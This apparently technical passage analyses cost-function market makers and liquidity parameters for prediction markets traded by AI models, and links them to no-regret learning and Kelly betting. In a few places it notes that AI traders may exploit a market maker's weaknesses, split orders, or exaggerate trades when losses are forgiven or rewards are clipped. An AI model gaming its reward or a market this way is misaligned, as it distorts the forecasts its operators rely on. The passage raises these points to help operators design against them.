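Sampling error does not depend on b. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N traders if their errors are independent. AI models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, so adding more of them may reduce this error much less. Dudík and colleagues do not analyze correlated beliefs.

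The bias is cb plus or minus a term of order b², where c depends on the cost function and the traders. For a yes-or-no LMSR that opens at 0.50, their equilibrium conditions lead to a simple exact formula. Let A be the sum of the traders' risk tolerances, which are in dollars and act much like budgets. Then

log-odds of the market price = A/(A + b) × log-odds of the price without a market maker,

where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The market maker behaves like one more trader, which believes the opening price and has a risk tolerance of b. This fits a result of Chen and Pennock, who show that the LMSR trades exactly as a risk-averse trader of this type would if it kept its expected utility constant.

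Suppose ten models have a risk tolerance of $10 each, for a total of A = $100, and would settle on 0.80 among themselves. With b = 10, the market settles at 0.78. With b = 28.9 it settles at 0.75, and with b = 100 it settles at 0.67. If more models join, raising b in proportion to A keeps the bias the same.

Convergence error, by contrast, falls as b rises. It shrinks roughly as γᵗ after t trades, where γ is 1 minus an amount proportional to b. When b is small, each trader needs only a few shares to move the price to the level it prefers, and the next trader then moves it again. The price settles only after the traders hold large enough positions that they don't want more, which takes many small trades.

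The simulations had five outcomes and ten traders, each with a risk tolerance of 1. The true probabilities were 92% for one outcome and 2% for each of the others. In each round, a randomly chosen trader made its best trade, and the results are averages over 20 random sequences of traders. A larger b gave a lower combined error when the market ran for a short time, but a smaller b did better when it ran for longer. The measured speeds matched the theory, which predicts that cutting the convergence error to a tenth takes about 23/b trades when b is small, or 230 trades at b = 0.1 and 2,300 at b = 0.01.

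Dudík and colleagues also compare one LMSR for all the outcomes with a separate yes-or-no LMSR for each. At the same bias, neither design needs more than about twice as many trades as the other. However, for ten outcomes, a joint LMSR with b = 100 can lose up to $230, while ten separate markets can lose up to $347 in total even if the operator halves b to 50.

The traders in this model never learn from the price. Each keeps its first estimate, so the market averages opinions and cannot combine different pieces of evidence. The results are therefore a better guide for AI systems that make noisy estimates from the same information than for those with private databases.

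### Letting liquidity grow with trading

An operator may not know in advance how much its models will trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) designed a version of the LMSR that adjusts to the amount of trading by replacing the constant b with α times the total number of shares sold, where α is a small positive number. The first trades move the price a lot, and later trades of the same size move it less.

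The worst-case loss is then at most C(q⁰), the cost function at the starting share counts, and the operator can make this bound as small as it likes. With α = 0.05 and starting counts of one Yes share and one No share, the bound is $1.07. The market maker can also make a profit whichever outcome occurs. If trading ends with 500 shares of each, it has collected about $534 and owes $500.

In exchange, the prices add up to more than 1, so the operator has to rescale them to get a forecast. When the share counts are equal and α = 0.05, Yes and No both cost 53.5 cents, so a model whose estimate is between 46.5% and 53.5% will not trade. On a public betting site, the operator's profit comes from people who bet for fun or overrate their knowledge. A market of only careful AI models may have no such traders, in which case no one has much reason to trade.

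The liquidity-sensitive LMSR can also be slow to react to news. Brahma and colleagues simulated traders who arrived one at a time, each with a noisy estimate of the true value, and traded a single share. When the true value jumped after a period of trading, the ordinary LMSR's price followed quickly but kept fluctuating, while the liquidity-sensitive LMSR's price took much longer to catch up. The one-share limit is partly responsible, because without it a model with enough money could correct the price in one large trade.

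Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, extend the idea to any set of securities. Their "perspective market" has the cost function b(v) × U(q/b(v)), where U is an ordinary cost function, v is the volume of trade so far, and b(v) grows with v. They also prove that every such design has to give something up. They list five properties an operator might want:

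- a limit on the loss
- no riskless profit for traders
- a price that never falls when someone buys
- liquidity that grows with volume
- a gap between buying and selling prices that shrinks toward zero as volume grows

No market with two or more securities can have all five properties if it sets prices from the trading history alone. A pair of one Yes share and one No share, which together always pay $1, shows the conflict. The third property implies that the pair's cost should not fall as traders buy more of it, but the fifth implies that it should fall toward $1 as volume grows. An ordinary cost function lacks growing liquidity. The perspective market lacks the third property, so a purchase could sometimes lower the price of the security bought, which makes the price harder to read as a forecast.

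A more radical option is to give up the limit on losses. Brahma and colleagues propose a market maker that uses each trade to update its estimate of the true value, and lowers its confidence in that estimate when many trades in a row go the same way. They compared it with an LMSR in 1,000 simulations in which the security paid between 0 and 100 points. When the true value moved by moderate jumps, their market maker earned 2,081 points on average and the LMSR lost 2,457. Its price was also closer to the true value. When the value could jump anywhere, their market maker still made a profit on average, but its worst loss was 50,184 points, compared with 8,384 for the LMSR. The simulated traders did not try to exploit the updating rule. An operator whose traders are capable AI models should expect some of them to find and exploit a weakness in it, so a guaranteed limit on losses is worth having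 even if the average result is worse.

### Learning the liquidity

When liquidity depends on the volume of trade, as in the perspective market, it can only go up. Nueve and colleagues let it move in both directions. Their operator starts with M cost functions C₁, …, C_M, such as LMSRs with different values of b, and gives each a weight wₖ. The market uses the mixture

C_mix(q; w) = (1/β) ln Σ wₖ exp(β Cₖ(q)),

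where β > 0 controls how the functions combine. A small β makes the mixture close to an average, and a large β makes it close to the highest of the Cₖ. After each trade, a learning algorithm changes the weights. It uses a signal that adds up two costs: how far trades move the price against the trader, and how much the market maker could lose on the shares it has sold.

Changing the weights while traders hold shares changes the cost function, so a trader could make a riskless profit by buying before the change and selling after it, or the reverse. To prevent this, each trader pays a fee equal to the largest drop in C_mix, over all share counts, that the change in weights causes. The fee is zero if there is no drop. Like any fee, it can make small corrections unprofitable.

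The worst-case loss is at most

maxₖ Bₖ + (ln M)/β + C_mix(q⁰; w₁) − minₒ ρ(o)·q⁰,

where Bₖ is the highest value of the k-th penalty at a certain outcome and ρ(o) lists what the securities pay in outcome o. For LMSRs with no shares outstanding at the start, the first and last terms are zero. Suppose the operator mixes two yes-or-no LMSRs with b = 20 and b = 100, gives them equal weights and sets β = 0.1. The bound is $69.35, almost the same as the $69.31 for a fixed b of 100. The operator therefore has to budget as if the market always had its highest liquidity.

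Nueve and colleagues also bound the market's regret, meaning how much worse it does on the signal than the best sequence of cost functions chosen in hindsight with a limited number of switches. Over T trades, regret grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average regret per trade goes to zero as T increases. The bound requires that one cost function clearly dominates the mixture at most times after an initial period, and that the fees and weight changes stay small.

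In the paper's simulation, the market mixed a low-liquidity and a high-liquidity LMSR. Liquidity dropped when trades kept going in one direction and rose when small trades canceled out. This protects the market maker from losses, but it may not suit an operator that wants information. A run of purchases may mean that several models have found good evidence, and the mechanism would then reduce what the next model can earn. The regret bound applies to the signal, and the paper leaves the effect on forecast accuracy for future work.

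### Spreading the loss over prices and time

Two market makers with the same worst-case loss can lose the money at very different times. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) studies when and at which prices the operator loses money on a yes-or-no question. The paper assumes that the correct price moves gradually as news arrives and reaches 0 or 1 by a known date. Whenever the correct price moves, the market price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to correct it profits at the operator's expense. The operator's expected rate of loss is half the liquidity at the current price times the variance of the correct price per unit of time.

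For an LMSR, the expected remaining loss at price p is b times the entropy of p, which is b ln 2 at 0.50 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Moallemi and colleagues call a market maker uniform if, after adjusting for the speed of the news, it loses the same fraction of its expected remaining loss at every price. They prove that no other design has a lower maximum for this fraction.

Which market maker is uniform depends on how news affects the question. If news comes as many small, independent pieces of evidence that add to the log-odds, the constant-product rule is uniform. An LMSR on the same question would lose a fraction about half as large at 0.99 as at 0.50. If the answer depends on whether a running total, such as a vote margin or a score difference, ends above zero, the uniform design is the one Paradigm's *pm-AMM* introduced for prediction markets. In that case, the constant-product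 rule's fractional loss grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1.

A uniform loss is a sensible default, but an operator that will act only if the forecast passes 50%, for example, values information near that threshold more. Moallemi and colleagues note that their method extends to designs that concentrate the subsidy there.

With a uniform design, the operator can choose when to spend the subsidy by changing the liquidity over time. In the vote-margin case, prices become more volatile as the deadline approaches, so keeping the expected rate of loss constant requires liquidity proportional to the square root of the time left. On a 100-day question, that means 71% of the initial liquidity on day 50 and 10% on day 99. An operator that needs a good forecast early can spend more of the subsidy at the start. In one example with the same total expected loss, the market starts with twice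 as much liquidity as the constant-rate version but has less liquidity than that version by the halfway point.

More simply, an LMSR operator can keep the current price and use a new b for later trades. Lowering b this way never increases the worst-case loss, but raising it can be expensive. Suppose a market opens at 0.50 with b = 20, and the operator doubles b when the price of Yes is 0.95. If the answer turns out to be No, traders can earn money at the higher rate by moving the price back down toward 0. The worst-case loss rises from $14 to $74, although a market with b = 40 from the start could have lost only $28.

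### Choosing b

A fixed b is the best starting point for most operators. The adaptive designs add fees or price gaps, and Nueve and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated trades. The operator can choose b in five steps, shown here for the $1,000 budget.

1. **Find the highest affordable b.** Divide the budget per question by ln(1/p), where p is the lowest opening price of any outcome. For 50 yes-or-no questions that open at 0.50, this gives 28.9.
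2. **Find the lowest b that makes research worthwhile.** A model that corrects an error of size d at price p expects to earn about b d²/(2p(1 − p)). If an extra search costs a model 5 cents and the operator wants it to correct 5-point errors near 0.50, b must be at least 10. Correcting 2-point errors would require 62.5. The operator could afford that only by cutting the list to 23 questions.
3. **Compare b with the models' money.** Raising the price from 0.50 to 0.95 costs 2.3b, or $66 when b = 28.9, so each model should have at least that much. If the models avoid risk, their combined risk tolerance should be at least 9b, or $260, to keep the final log-odds within 10% of what the models would settle on by themselves.
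4. **Consider how many trades there will be.** If risk-averse models will trade only once or twice each, choose a value near the top of the range. If they can trade for many rounds, a lower b reduces both the bias and the cost. Risk-neutral models with enough money need only the minimum from step 2.
5. **Test the choice on resolved questions.** Use questions whose answers the models cannot know, and run the market with a third of the chosen b, the chosen b and three times that value. Then take the smallest b whose final prices score about as well as the best. A few dozen questions will reveal only large differences.

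## Reading the market maker as a no-regret learning algorithm

Raising b makes the price respond less to each trade, just as lowering a machine-learning algorithm's learning rate makes it respond less to each new piece of data. Chen and Vaughan show that every market maker with a convex cost function performs the same calculation as a known type of learning algorithm, with trades as its data, and that a limit on the operator's loss translates into a guarantee about how well the algorithm learns.

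This guarantee doesn't imply that the price will be almost as good as the best trader's forecast. A different market model does have a result like that, but it relies on assumptions that an operator's market doesn't meet.

### Learning from expert advice

In each of T rounds, an algorithm decides how much weight wᵢ to give each of N experts. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each expert i then incurs a loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm incurs the weighted average, Σ wᵢℓᵢ. The theory's guarantees require no assumptions about where the losses come from, so they hold even if an adversary picks them.

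*Regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best over all T rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its worst-case regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

The obvious method, Follow the Leader, puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far, but it can fail badly. Suppose two experts have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, and after that their losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). In every round after the first, the current leader loses 1. After 10,001 rounds, each expert has lost about 5,000 and the algorithm has lost about 10,000.

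*Follow the Regularized Leader* prevents these swings by adding a penalty. It picks the weights that minimize

Σ wᵢLᵢ + R(w)/η,

where Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, R is a convex function called the regularizer, and η is the learning rate. If R is the negative of entropy, Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, the result is an algorithm called Weighted Majority:

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σ exp(−ηLⱼ).

With η = 0.01, Weighted Majority keeps both weights within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in the alternating example. Its regret is about 13, compared with about 5,000 for Follow the Leader.

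### Outcomes as experts, trades as losses

The LMSR price formula has the same form as the Weighted Majority weights, with shares sold in place of losses. Chen and Vaughan generalize this correspondence. After each round, their algorithm simulates selling εℓᵢ shares of each security i to the market maker, where ε is a small positive number. The share counts are then qᵢ = −εLᵢ, and the algorithm uses the new prices as its weights.

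| In the market | In the learning algorithm |
|---|---|
| Outcome i | Expert i |
| Price of security i | Weight on expert i |
| Sale of εℓᵢ shares of security i to the market maker | Loss ℓᵢ of expert i |
| Penalty R | Regularizer R |
| Liquidity relative to trade size, b/ε | Inverse of the learning rate, 1/η |

By the duality formula for cost functions, the market's prices maximize p·q − R(p). With q = −εL, this is the same as minimizing Σ pᵢLᵢ + R(p)/ε, which is Follow the Regularized Leader. *Efficient market making via convex optimization, and a connection to online learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2013) draws the same parallel in a general framework where the operator can sell any set of securities with bounded payoffs.

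Each purchase of shares in an outcome counts as a gain, or negative loss, for the expert representing that outcome. In the earlier example with b = 100, models A, B and C bought 40.5, 98.1 and −53.9 Yes shares, so the "Yes" expert's total gain is 84.7. Weighted Majority with η = 1/100 gives that expert a weight of e^0.847/(e^0.847 + 1) = 0.70, which was the market's final price.

### From a bounded loss to a bounded regret

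The guarantee requires prices that do not move too fast. Chen and Vaughan call prices φ-stable if the sum of |∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ| over all pairs i and j never exceeds φ. They prove that a market with φ-stable prices and a worst-case loss of B gives an algorithm whose regret is at most √(2BφT).

The proof starts with a single trade r of at most ε shares in each security. The trader pays C(q + r) − C(q). At the prices p quoted just before the trade, the same shares would have cost p·r. During the trade, the total price movement grows from zero to at most εφ and averages at most εφ/2, so the two amounts differ by at most ε × εφ/2 = ε²φ/2.

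Now consider all T simulated trades. By the definition of B,

maxᵢ qᵢ − [C(q) − C(0)] ≤ B.

Because q = −εL, the first term is −ε minᵢ Lᵢ. The second term is the money collected. The pre-trade prices are the algorithm's weights, so at those prices the trades would have brought in −ε times the algorithm's total loss, L_A. The money actually collected is at most Tε²φ/2 more than that. Therefore

ε(L_A − minᵢ Lᵢ) ≤ B + Tε²φ/2.

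Dividing by ε shows that regret is at most B/ε + εφT/2. This bound is smallest when ε = √(2B/(φT)), which makes the two terms equal and their sum √(2BφT).

For the LMSR, ∂pᵢ/∂qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/b, and ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ/b when i and j differ. The absolute values add up to (2/b)(1 − Σ pᵢ²), so φ = 2/b is large enough. With B = b ln N, the bound becomes

√(2 × b ln N × (2/b) × T) = 2√(T ln N),

the standard guarantee for Weighted Majority. With two outcomes and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 166.5, or 0.017 a round. (For two outcomes φ is really only 1/b, which lowers the bound to 117.7.)

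The parameter b cancels because the algorithm chooses the size of the simulated trades, and only b/ε matters. In a real market, traders choose the size. If no trade is larger than one share, the setting that gives 166.5 corresponds to b = 120.

Regret multiplied by ε is the amount in dollars that the operator would lose if it sold every bundle at the price quoted before the trade and the outcome with the most shares sold then happened. In the three-model example, an operator that sold this way would have collected $36.0 for the 84.7 Yes shares and lost $48.7 if the answer was Yes. The real market maker collected $51.1 and lost $33.6, which is $15.1 less, because it moves the price during each trade. This difference disappears if the market maker splits every trade into infinitely small pieces. Nueve and Waggoner (2025), in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, prove that the market maker's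 worst-case loss is then equivalent to the regret of a continuous-time version of Follow the Regularized Leader.

An operator would like both B and φ to be small, but lowering one tends to raise the other. Abernethy and colleagues measure the depth of a market by a number β, which is larger when prices move more slowly. They show that the worst-case loss is at least βD²/8, where D is the diameter of the set of possible payoffs. On a yes-or-no question, this minimum is b/2 for both the LMSR and the quadratic market maker. The quadratic market maker's worst-case loss is exactly b/2, and the LMSR's is 0.69b.

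The comparison reverses when there are many outcomes. The quadratic market maker corresponds to online gradient descent, an algorithm that shifts the weights directly against the latest losses. Chen and Vaughan's regret bound for it is N√T. With 100 outcomes and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed the number of rounds. Measuring price movement by β instead improves the bound to √(NT), or 1,000, which is still higher than the LMSR's bound of 429.

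### What the bound doesn't cover

The experts in this theorem are the outcomes. The AI models that trade in the market appear only as the source of the losses, so the theorem does not imply that the price is as good as the best model's forecast.

The "best expert" is the outcome whose security sold the most shares, which may not be the outcome that happens. Suppose ten models misread the same press release and keep buying No until its price is 0.95, and the answer turns out to be Yes. The market maker's regret is low because it moved its weight to the outcome the trades favored, but its forecast was very poor, since it gave Yes a probability of only 0.05.

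The theorem also holds for every possible sequence of trades, including random and deliberately misleading ones, so it gives the operator no reason to think that the price reflects honest forecasts. The argument for honesty is separate and comes from the proper scoring rule behind the cost function.

The bound is weak for a short market, even as a statement about learning. With ten trades on a yes-or-no question, the sharper version allows a regret of 3.7, or 0.37 per trade. An algorithm that kept its weights equal regardless of the trades would have a regret of at most 0.50 per trade.

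Chen and Vaughan write that the connection "hints at" why markets produce accurate estimates. A full explanation would have to say how traders behave, and *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) points out that Chen and Vaughan's analysis does not model traders directly. The theorem is more useful for designing market makers than for explaining accuracy. Chen and Vaughan cite earlier work that used a learning algorithm for rankings to approximate LMSR prices for bets on the order of finish, where exact prices are too hard to compute.

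### When the traders are the experts

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) compares the price with the best trader. The traders bet on a series of yes-or-no questions and carry their winnings forward. Each follows the Kelly rule, staking the share of its wealth that maximizes its expected log wealth.

Suppose trader i has wealth wᵢ and belief pᵢ, and the price of Yes is m. If pᵢ is above m, the Kelly stake on Yes is (pᵢ − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth. If pᵢ is below m, it stakes (m − pᵢ)/m on No. A model that believes 80% and sees a price of 0.50 therefore stakes 60% of its money. (The heuristic in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* would have it stake 30%.) In both cases, the trader's net demand for Yes shares is

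wᵢ(pᵢ − m) / (m(1 − m)),

where a negative number is a bet on No. An auctioneer sets the price so that all the bets cancel. If total wealth is 1, this requires

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

so the price is the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs.

Trader i ends up with wᵢpᵢ/m if the answer is Yes and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it is No. Bayes' law gives the same formulas for updating the probability that trader i is the right one to believe, starting from wᵢ, so the market's weights update correctly even though no trader learns anything.

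The regret bound follows in two lines. Let L be the market's total log loss, the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each actual outcome, and let Lᵢ be the same sum for trader i. After any number of questions, trader i's wealth is wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is now its starting wealth. No trader can have more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The bound applies to every trader and to any sequence of questions and answers. So if ten models start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss is never more than 2.30 above the best model's, however many questions there are. Chen and Vaughan's bound, by contrast, grows with √T.

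The table follows three models that start with a third of the money each.

| Question | Beliefs of A, B, C | Price | Answer | Wealth afterward of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.63 | Yes | 63%, 26%, 11% |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75 | No | 25%, 42%, 33% |

Model A is ahead after two questions but loses 60% of its wealth on one confident mistake. Over all three questions, model B has the lowest log loss, 2.12. The market's log loss is 2.34, and the gap of 0.22 is well within the limit of ln 3 = 1.10.

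This result is closer to what an operator wants, but it applies to a market that, unlike a cost-function market, has no market maker always quoting a price. It also has no subsidy, because the auctioneer neither gains nor loses money. All the bets on a question clear at one price, whereas in an LMSR the models trade in turn and each purchase moves the price.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price and don't use the price to infer what others know. The first assumption is unrealistic for a market with five or ten AI models, each holding a large share of the money. The second means that the market does not pool evidence, so if two models each reach 80% from independent evidence, the price stays at 80%, as a simple average would. The price is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single model, but not as well as someone who knows what all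 the models know.

A common variant, fractional Kelly betting, relaxes the second assumption by having each trader stake only a fraction λ of the full Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the trader's own belief and m is the market price. The price becomes an average of the original beliefs with weights proportional to λᵢwᵢ, so a model's influence depends on its confidence (λᵢ) as well as its wealth (wᵢ).

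The drawback is that wealth then moves more slowly toward the accurate traders. In simulations with 100 traders whose fixed beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, full Kelly betting made the price follow the observed frequency of the event very closely. With λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating, as if older results gradually counted for less.

An operator can also use the Kelly calculation without running a market. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, treats forecasting models as Kelly bettors and has them bet against each other at each forecast update. Their bankrolls serve as credibility weights, which can change before the outcome is known. In Beuoy's simulations, this method generally distinguished correct models from incorrect ones better than the average log loss or Brier score did. It is appealing when the operator already trusts the models' forecasts.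 Keeping reports honest is a separate problem when a model can adjust them to gain weight, and some other learning algorithms address it.

### Trades as descent steps

Gradient descent minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A risk-neutral, myopic trader with belief μ also minimizes a function, in effect, by choosing the share counts q that make C(q) − μ·q as small as possible. The slope of this function is the current price minus the trader's belief. In a cost-function market, the trader reaches the minimum in one trade, and the next trader, with a different belief, moves to the minimum of its own function. The last price then reflects only the last trader's belief, apart from anything that trader inferred from earlier prices.

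If each trade is a smaller step, the price can settle near the traders' average belief. *Interpreting prediction markets* (Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, 2012) studies Kelly bettors who arrive at random, with beliefs drawn from a fixed distribution. They trade with an automated market maker that changes its price only after each order. A Kelly bettor's demand equals its wealth times the slope of its expected log score at the current price. Each order is therefore a noisy step toward the price with the best average expected score, which is the mean belief. This procedure is called stochastic mirror descent. "Mirror" means that the steps change the share counts, which the cost function turns into prices.

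In their example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each trader sees six flips. The traders start out mildly confident that the coin is fair, so their mean belief is 58.6%. In an LMSR with b = 10, the price was far from this mean after almost every one of about 2,000 trades, while the running average of the price stayed close to it. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that an operator should average the prices. They also suggest raising liquidity in proportion to √t, where t is the number of trades so far, which is the same as lowering the learning rate. (Nueve and colleagues go further and let a learning algorithm set the liquidity.)

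Averaging prices works well when the models have the same kind of information and differ mostly by noise, but it works badly when a late trader has new evidence, because most of the averaged prices are from before that evidence arrived. In the coin example, even a perfect average wastes information, since anyone who had seen all of the roughly 12,000 flips would put the chance of heads very close to 60%.

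In *Convergence Analysis of Prediction Markets via Randomized Subspace Descent*, Frongillo and Reid analyze risk-averse traders that choose the best trade given what they already hold. Each trade lowers the combined risk of the trader and the market maker while everyone else's position stays the same. This matches coordinate descent, which minimizes a function by adjusting a few variables at a time. The market needs on the order of 1/δ trades to get within δ of the lowest possible total risk, or ln(1/δ) if the cost function is smooth enough. These rates hold even if traders find only a fixed fraction of the available gain each time, so they may still apply to language models that trade imperfectly.

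The price such a market settles at depends on the traders' attitude to risk as well as their beliefs. Suppose two models with equal resources trade only with each other, and one gives an event a 90% probability while the other gives it 50%. If both are Kelly bettors, the price settles at the average of their probabilities, 0.70. If both have the constant risk tolerance that Dudík and colleagues assume, the price settles at 0.75, the probability given by averaging their log-odds.

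### A market designed around gradient descent

Nueve and Waggoner start from a learning algorithm and build a market to match. They split what a trader pays in an ordinary cost-function market into the pre-trade price of the bundle, p·r, and an extra charge for the movement of the price during the trade. Their "smooth quadratic" market replaces the extra charge with a simpler one:

payment = p·r + (L/2)‖r‖².

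Here ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared share counts in the bundle, and L is a constant large enough that the new charge is never below the old one. Traders therefore still cannot make a riskless profit, and the operator loses no more than before on any given sequence of trades.

The trader's best bundle is now r = (μ − p)/L, which is one step of gradient descent. The price moves toward the trader's belief but stops short of it. Suppose the prices come from an LMSR with b = 100, L is 0.01, and the price of Yes is 0.50. A model that gives Yes an 80% chance buys 30 Yes shares and sells 30 No shares. It pays $9.00, compared with $4.43 for the same trade in the ordinary market, and the price of Yes rises to 0.65. If more traders with the same belief arrive, their trades move the price to 0.71, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.78. Nueve and Waggoner call this incremental incentive compatibility and prove that the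 price converges to the shared belief.

They do not claim that a single trade brings the price to the trader's belief, which is the property that lets an operator read an LMSR price as a forecast. The operator could still work out the belief from the order, assuming that the model is myopic, risk-neutral and not short of money. In the example, the belief is the price of 0.50 plus L times the 30 shares, which gives 0.80.

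A trader can also reduce these savings by splitting its order. Ten trades of three shares incur a smaller total quadratic charge than one trade of thirty, and as the trades get smaller, the total payment approaches what the ordinary market would charge. In the example, the model's single best trade has an expected profit of $9.00, but the model could get close to the $19.27 available in the LMSR by splitting its orders finely enough. An AI trader can do this easily, so an operator should budget for the ordinary market's worst-case loss unless it limits the number of trades.

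Nueve and Waggoner's simulations also converged when traders had limited budgets or could only buy, but in all these cases the traders shared one belief. Competing models would normally hold different beliefs, and Nueve and Waggoner leave that case for future work. The only result they prove for a version whose liquidity grows with trading volume is that riskless profit is impossible.

### Other algorithms as markets

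Frongillo and colleagues suggest that general-purpose learning algorithms could replace traditional market makers. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) lists some familiar methods that already have a market form, including two regression penalties that keep coefficients from growing too large. The "ridge" penalty, which shrinks every coefficient toward zero, acts like an extra participant that always quotes zero and has some capital behind its quote. The "lasso" penalty, which sets small coefficients exactly to zero, acts like a proportional trading fee. If an operator charges 2 cents a share and the price is 0.60, an AI system whose estimate is between 58% and 62% will not trade.

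Cotton also asks whether the cost function has to be convex, as Follow the Regularized Leader requires. A market rules out riskless profit as long as the average price per share of every possible trade stays within the range of payoffs, and a non-convex cost function can meet that condition. But a myopic, risk-neutral trader that has a best trade will always move the market to a point where the cost function touches its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never rises above it. A non-convex market therefore behaves like a convex one with some positions missing, so an operator has little reason to choose it.

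A more promising variation adds random noise to the experts' totals instead of a penalty. The algorithm follows whichever expert then has the highest total, and each expert's weight is its probability of leading. *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2022) shows that, for a large class of noise distributions, this is equivalent to Follow the Regularized Leader and produces a cost-function market whose cost function is the expected value of the highest noisy total. One standard noise distribution gives the LMSR. Noise that is correlated within groups of outcomes gives a "nested logit" market, in which buying one outcome affects the prices of the others in its group most.

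Suppose a drug market has the outcomes "approved in May", "approved in June" and "not approved", with the two approvals in one group. With b = 100 and moderately correlated noise (a nesting parameter of 0.5), the market opens at prices of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41. If a model buys 50 shares of "approved in May", the price of "approved in June" falls by 40% and the price of "not approved" falls by 18%. In an LMSR with the same b and opening prices, both would fall by 16%. The nested version suits an operator that expects most news to be about timing. Because every price reflects that expectation, a model that has news about approval in May but no view on the odds between "approved in June" and "not approved" has to make a second trade to leave those odds unchanged.

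## Turning trading profit into a reward for a model

A myopic trader moves the price to its belief only if it values every dollar of expected profit equally and can afford the trade. Whether an AI model meets these conditions depends on what it receives as money. If profit is a training reward, both conditions hold unless the developer alters the reward, because the training algorithm raises average reward and the model has no balance to run out of. A model that trades from a running balance can run out of money. A model whose prompt tells it to maximize its payoff may receive nothing for doing so, and its trades then depend on how well it understands and follows the instruction.

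### Balances that limit the trade

Because an LMSR trade pays b times the improvement in log score, a trader that can lose at most B cannot lower a price of pᵢ below

pᵢ e^(−B/b).

With b = 100, a model that raises Yes from 0.50 to 0.90 lowers No to 0.10 and risks losing 100 ln 5 ≈ $160.94. A model with only $100 can lower No no further than 0.184, so it can raise Yes only to 0.816. The same limit applies to any single agent on the first question in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, however confident it is.

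On a yes-or-no question, the operator at least learns that the model's belief is 0.816 or higher. With three outcomes, the operator may learn much less. Suppose "approve", "reject" and "postpone" each open at one-third, and a model with $20 believes their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. It can't lower any price below 0.273, so its best trade leaves prices of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. The price of "reject" ends up below the model's estimate of 30%, and a model with the estimates for "reject" and "postpone" swapped would make the same trade. The deposit rule of Fortnow and Sami avoids this problem. It also prevents a trader from exaggerating its budget or gaining by splitting its trade between two identities.

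The simpler solution is to match balances to b. A model may have to reverse another model's bad trade completely. If the operator wants each model to be able to move the price anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, each needs b ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94b, per question. That is $294 when b = 100, and $85 when b = 28.9, the value a $20 subsidy allows. If models have $100 each per question, b should be at most 34. A single balance covering fifty open questions would have to be fifty times as large to give the same guarantee. Separate balances are easier to manage, and they prevent a loss on one question from shrinking a model's trades on the next.

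Models that agree can pool their money. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, prove that in an LMSR, two traders with the same belief and budgets B and B′ move the price as far as one trader with B + B′. In the example above, a second model with the same 90% belief needs only $60.9 to take the price from 0.816 to 0.90. The result also covers separate LMSRs on several questions, but the quadratic rule has no such general guarantee. (In the smooth quadratic market of Nueve and Waggoner, the price converged at a rate proportional to the traders' budgets.)

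Devanur and colleagues suggest that an operator could therefore set b from the traders' combined budgets, so ten models with $30 each would count as one with $300. This is risky when models have different information. If only one model can query the trial database, the other models' balances don't help it unless those models infer its evidence from its trade.

The program should also refuse any trade that could cost more than the model's balance. Suppose it instead forgives losses beyond $100. With b = 100 and a price of 0.50, a model that believes the event is 80% likely expects to make $19.3 by moving the price to 0.80. If it pushes the price almost to 1, it gains about $69.3 when it is right and loses only $100 when it is wrong, for an expected profit of $35.5. Exaggerating is more profitable than trading honestly for any belief above about 60%. A developer who cuts off large negative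 rewards during training creates the same incentive.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse trader gives up some expected profit to avoid large losses. Dudík and colleagues model this with exponential utility, in which a trader values wealth *W* at −(1/*a*)e^(−*aW*). A trader with a larger *a* is more risk-averse, and 1/*a* is the trader's risk tolerance in dollars.

Suppose a trader with belief π moves the price of Yes from p to p′ and holds no other shares. Putting its LMSR profit for each outcome into the utility function gives an expected utility of

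−(1/a) [π (p/p′)^(ab) + (1 − π) ((1 − p)/(1 − p′))^(ab)].

At the best p′, the slope is zero:

π p^(ab) / p′^(ab+1) = (1 − π) (1 − p)^(ab) / (1 − p′)^(ab+1).

Collecting the p′ terms on one side and taking logs gives

log-odds of p′ = (log-odds of π + ab × log-odds of p) / (1 + ab).

The new price lies between the old price and the trader's belief. With ab = 1, a model that believes the probability is 90% moves the price only from 0.50 to 0.75. The table compares this with the effect of a limited balance, using the same belief and opening price, with b = 100.

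| Balance, or risk tolerance | Final price with a limited balance | Final price with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| $100 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| $200 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| $1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

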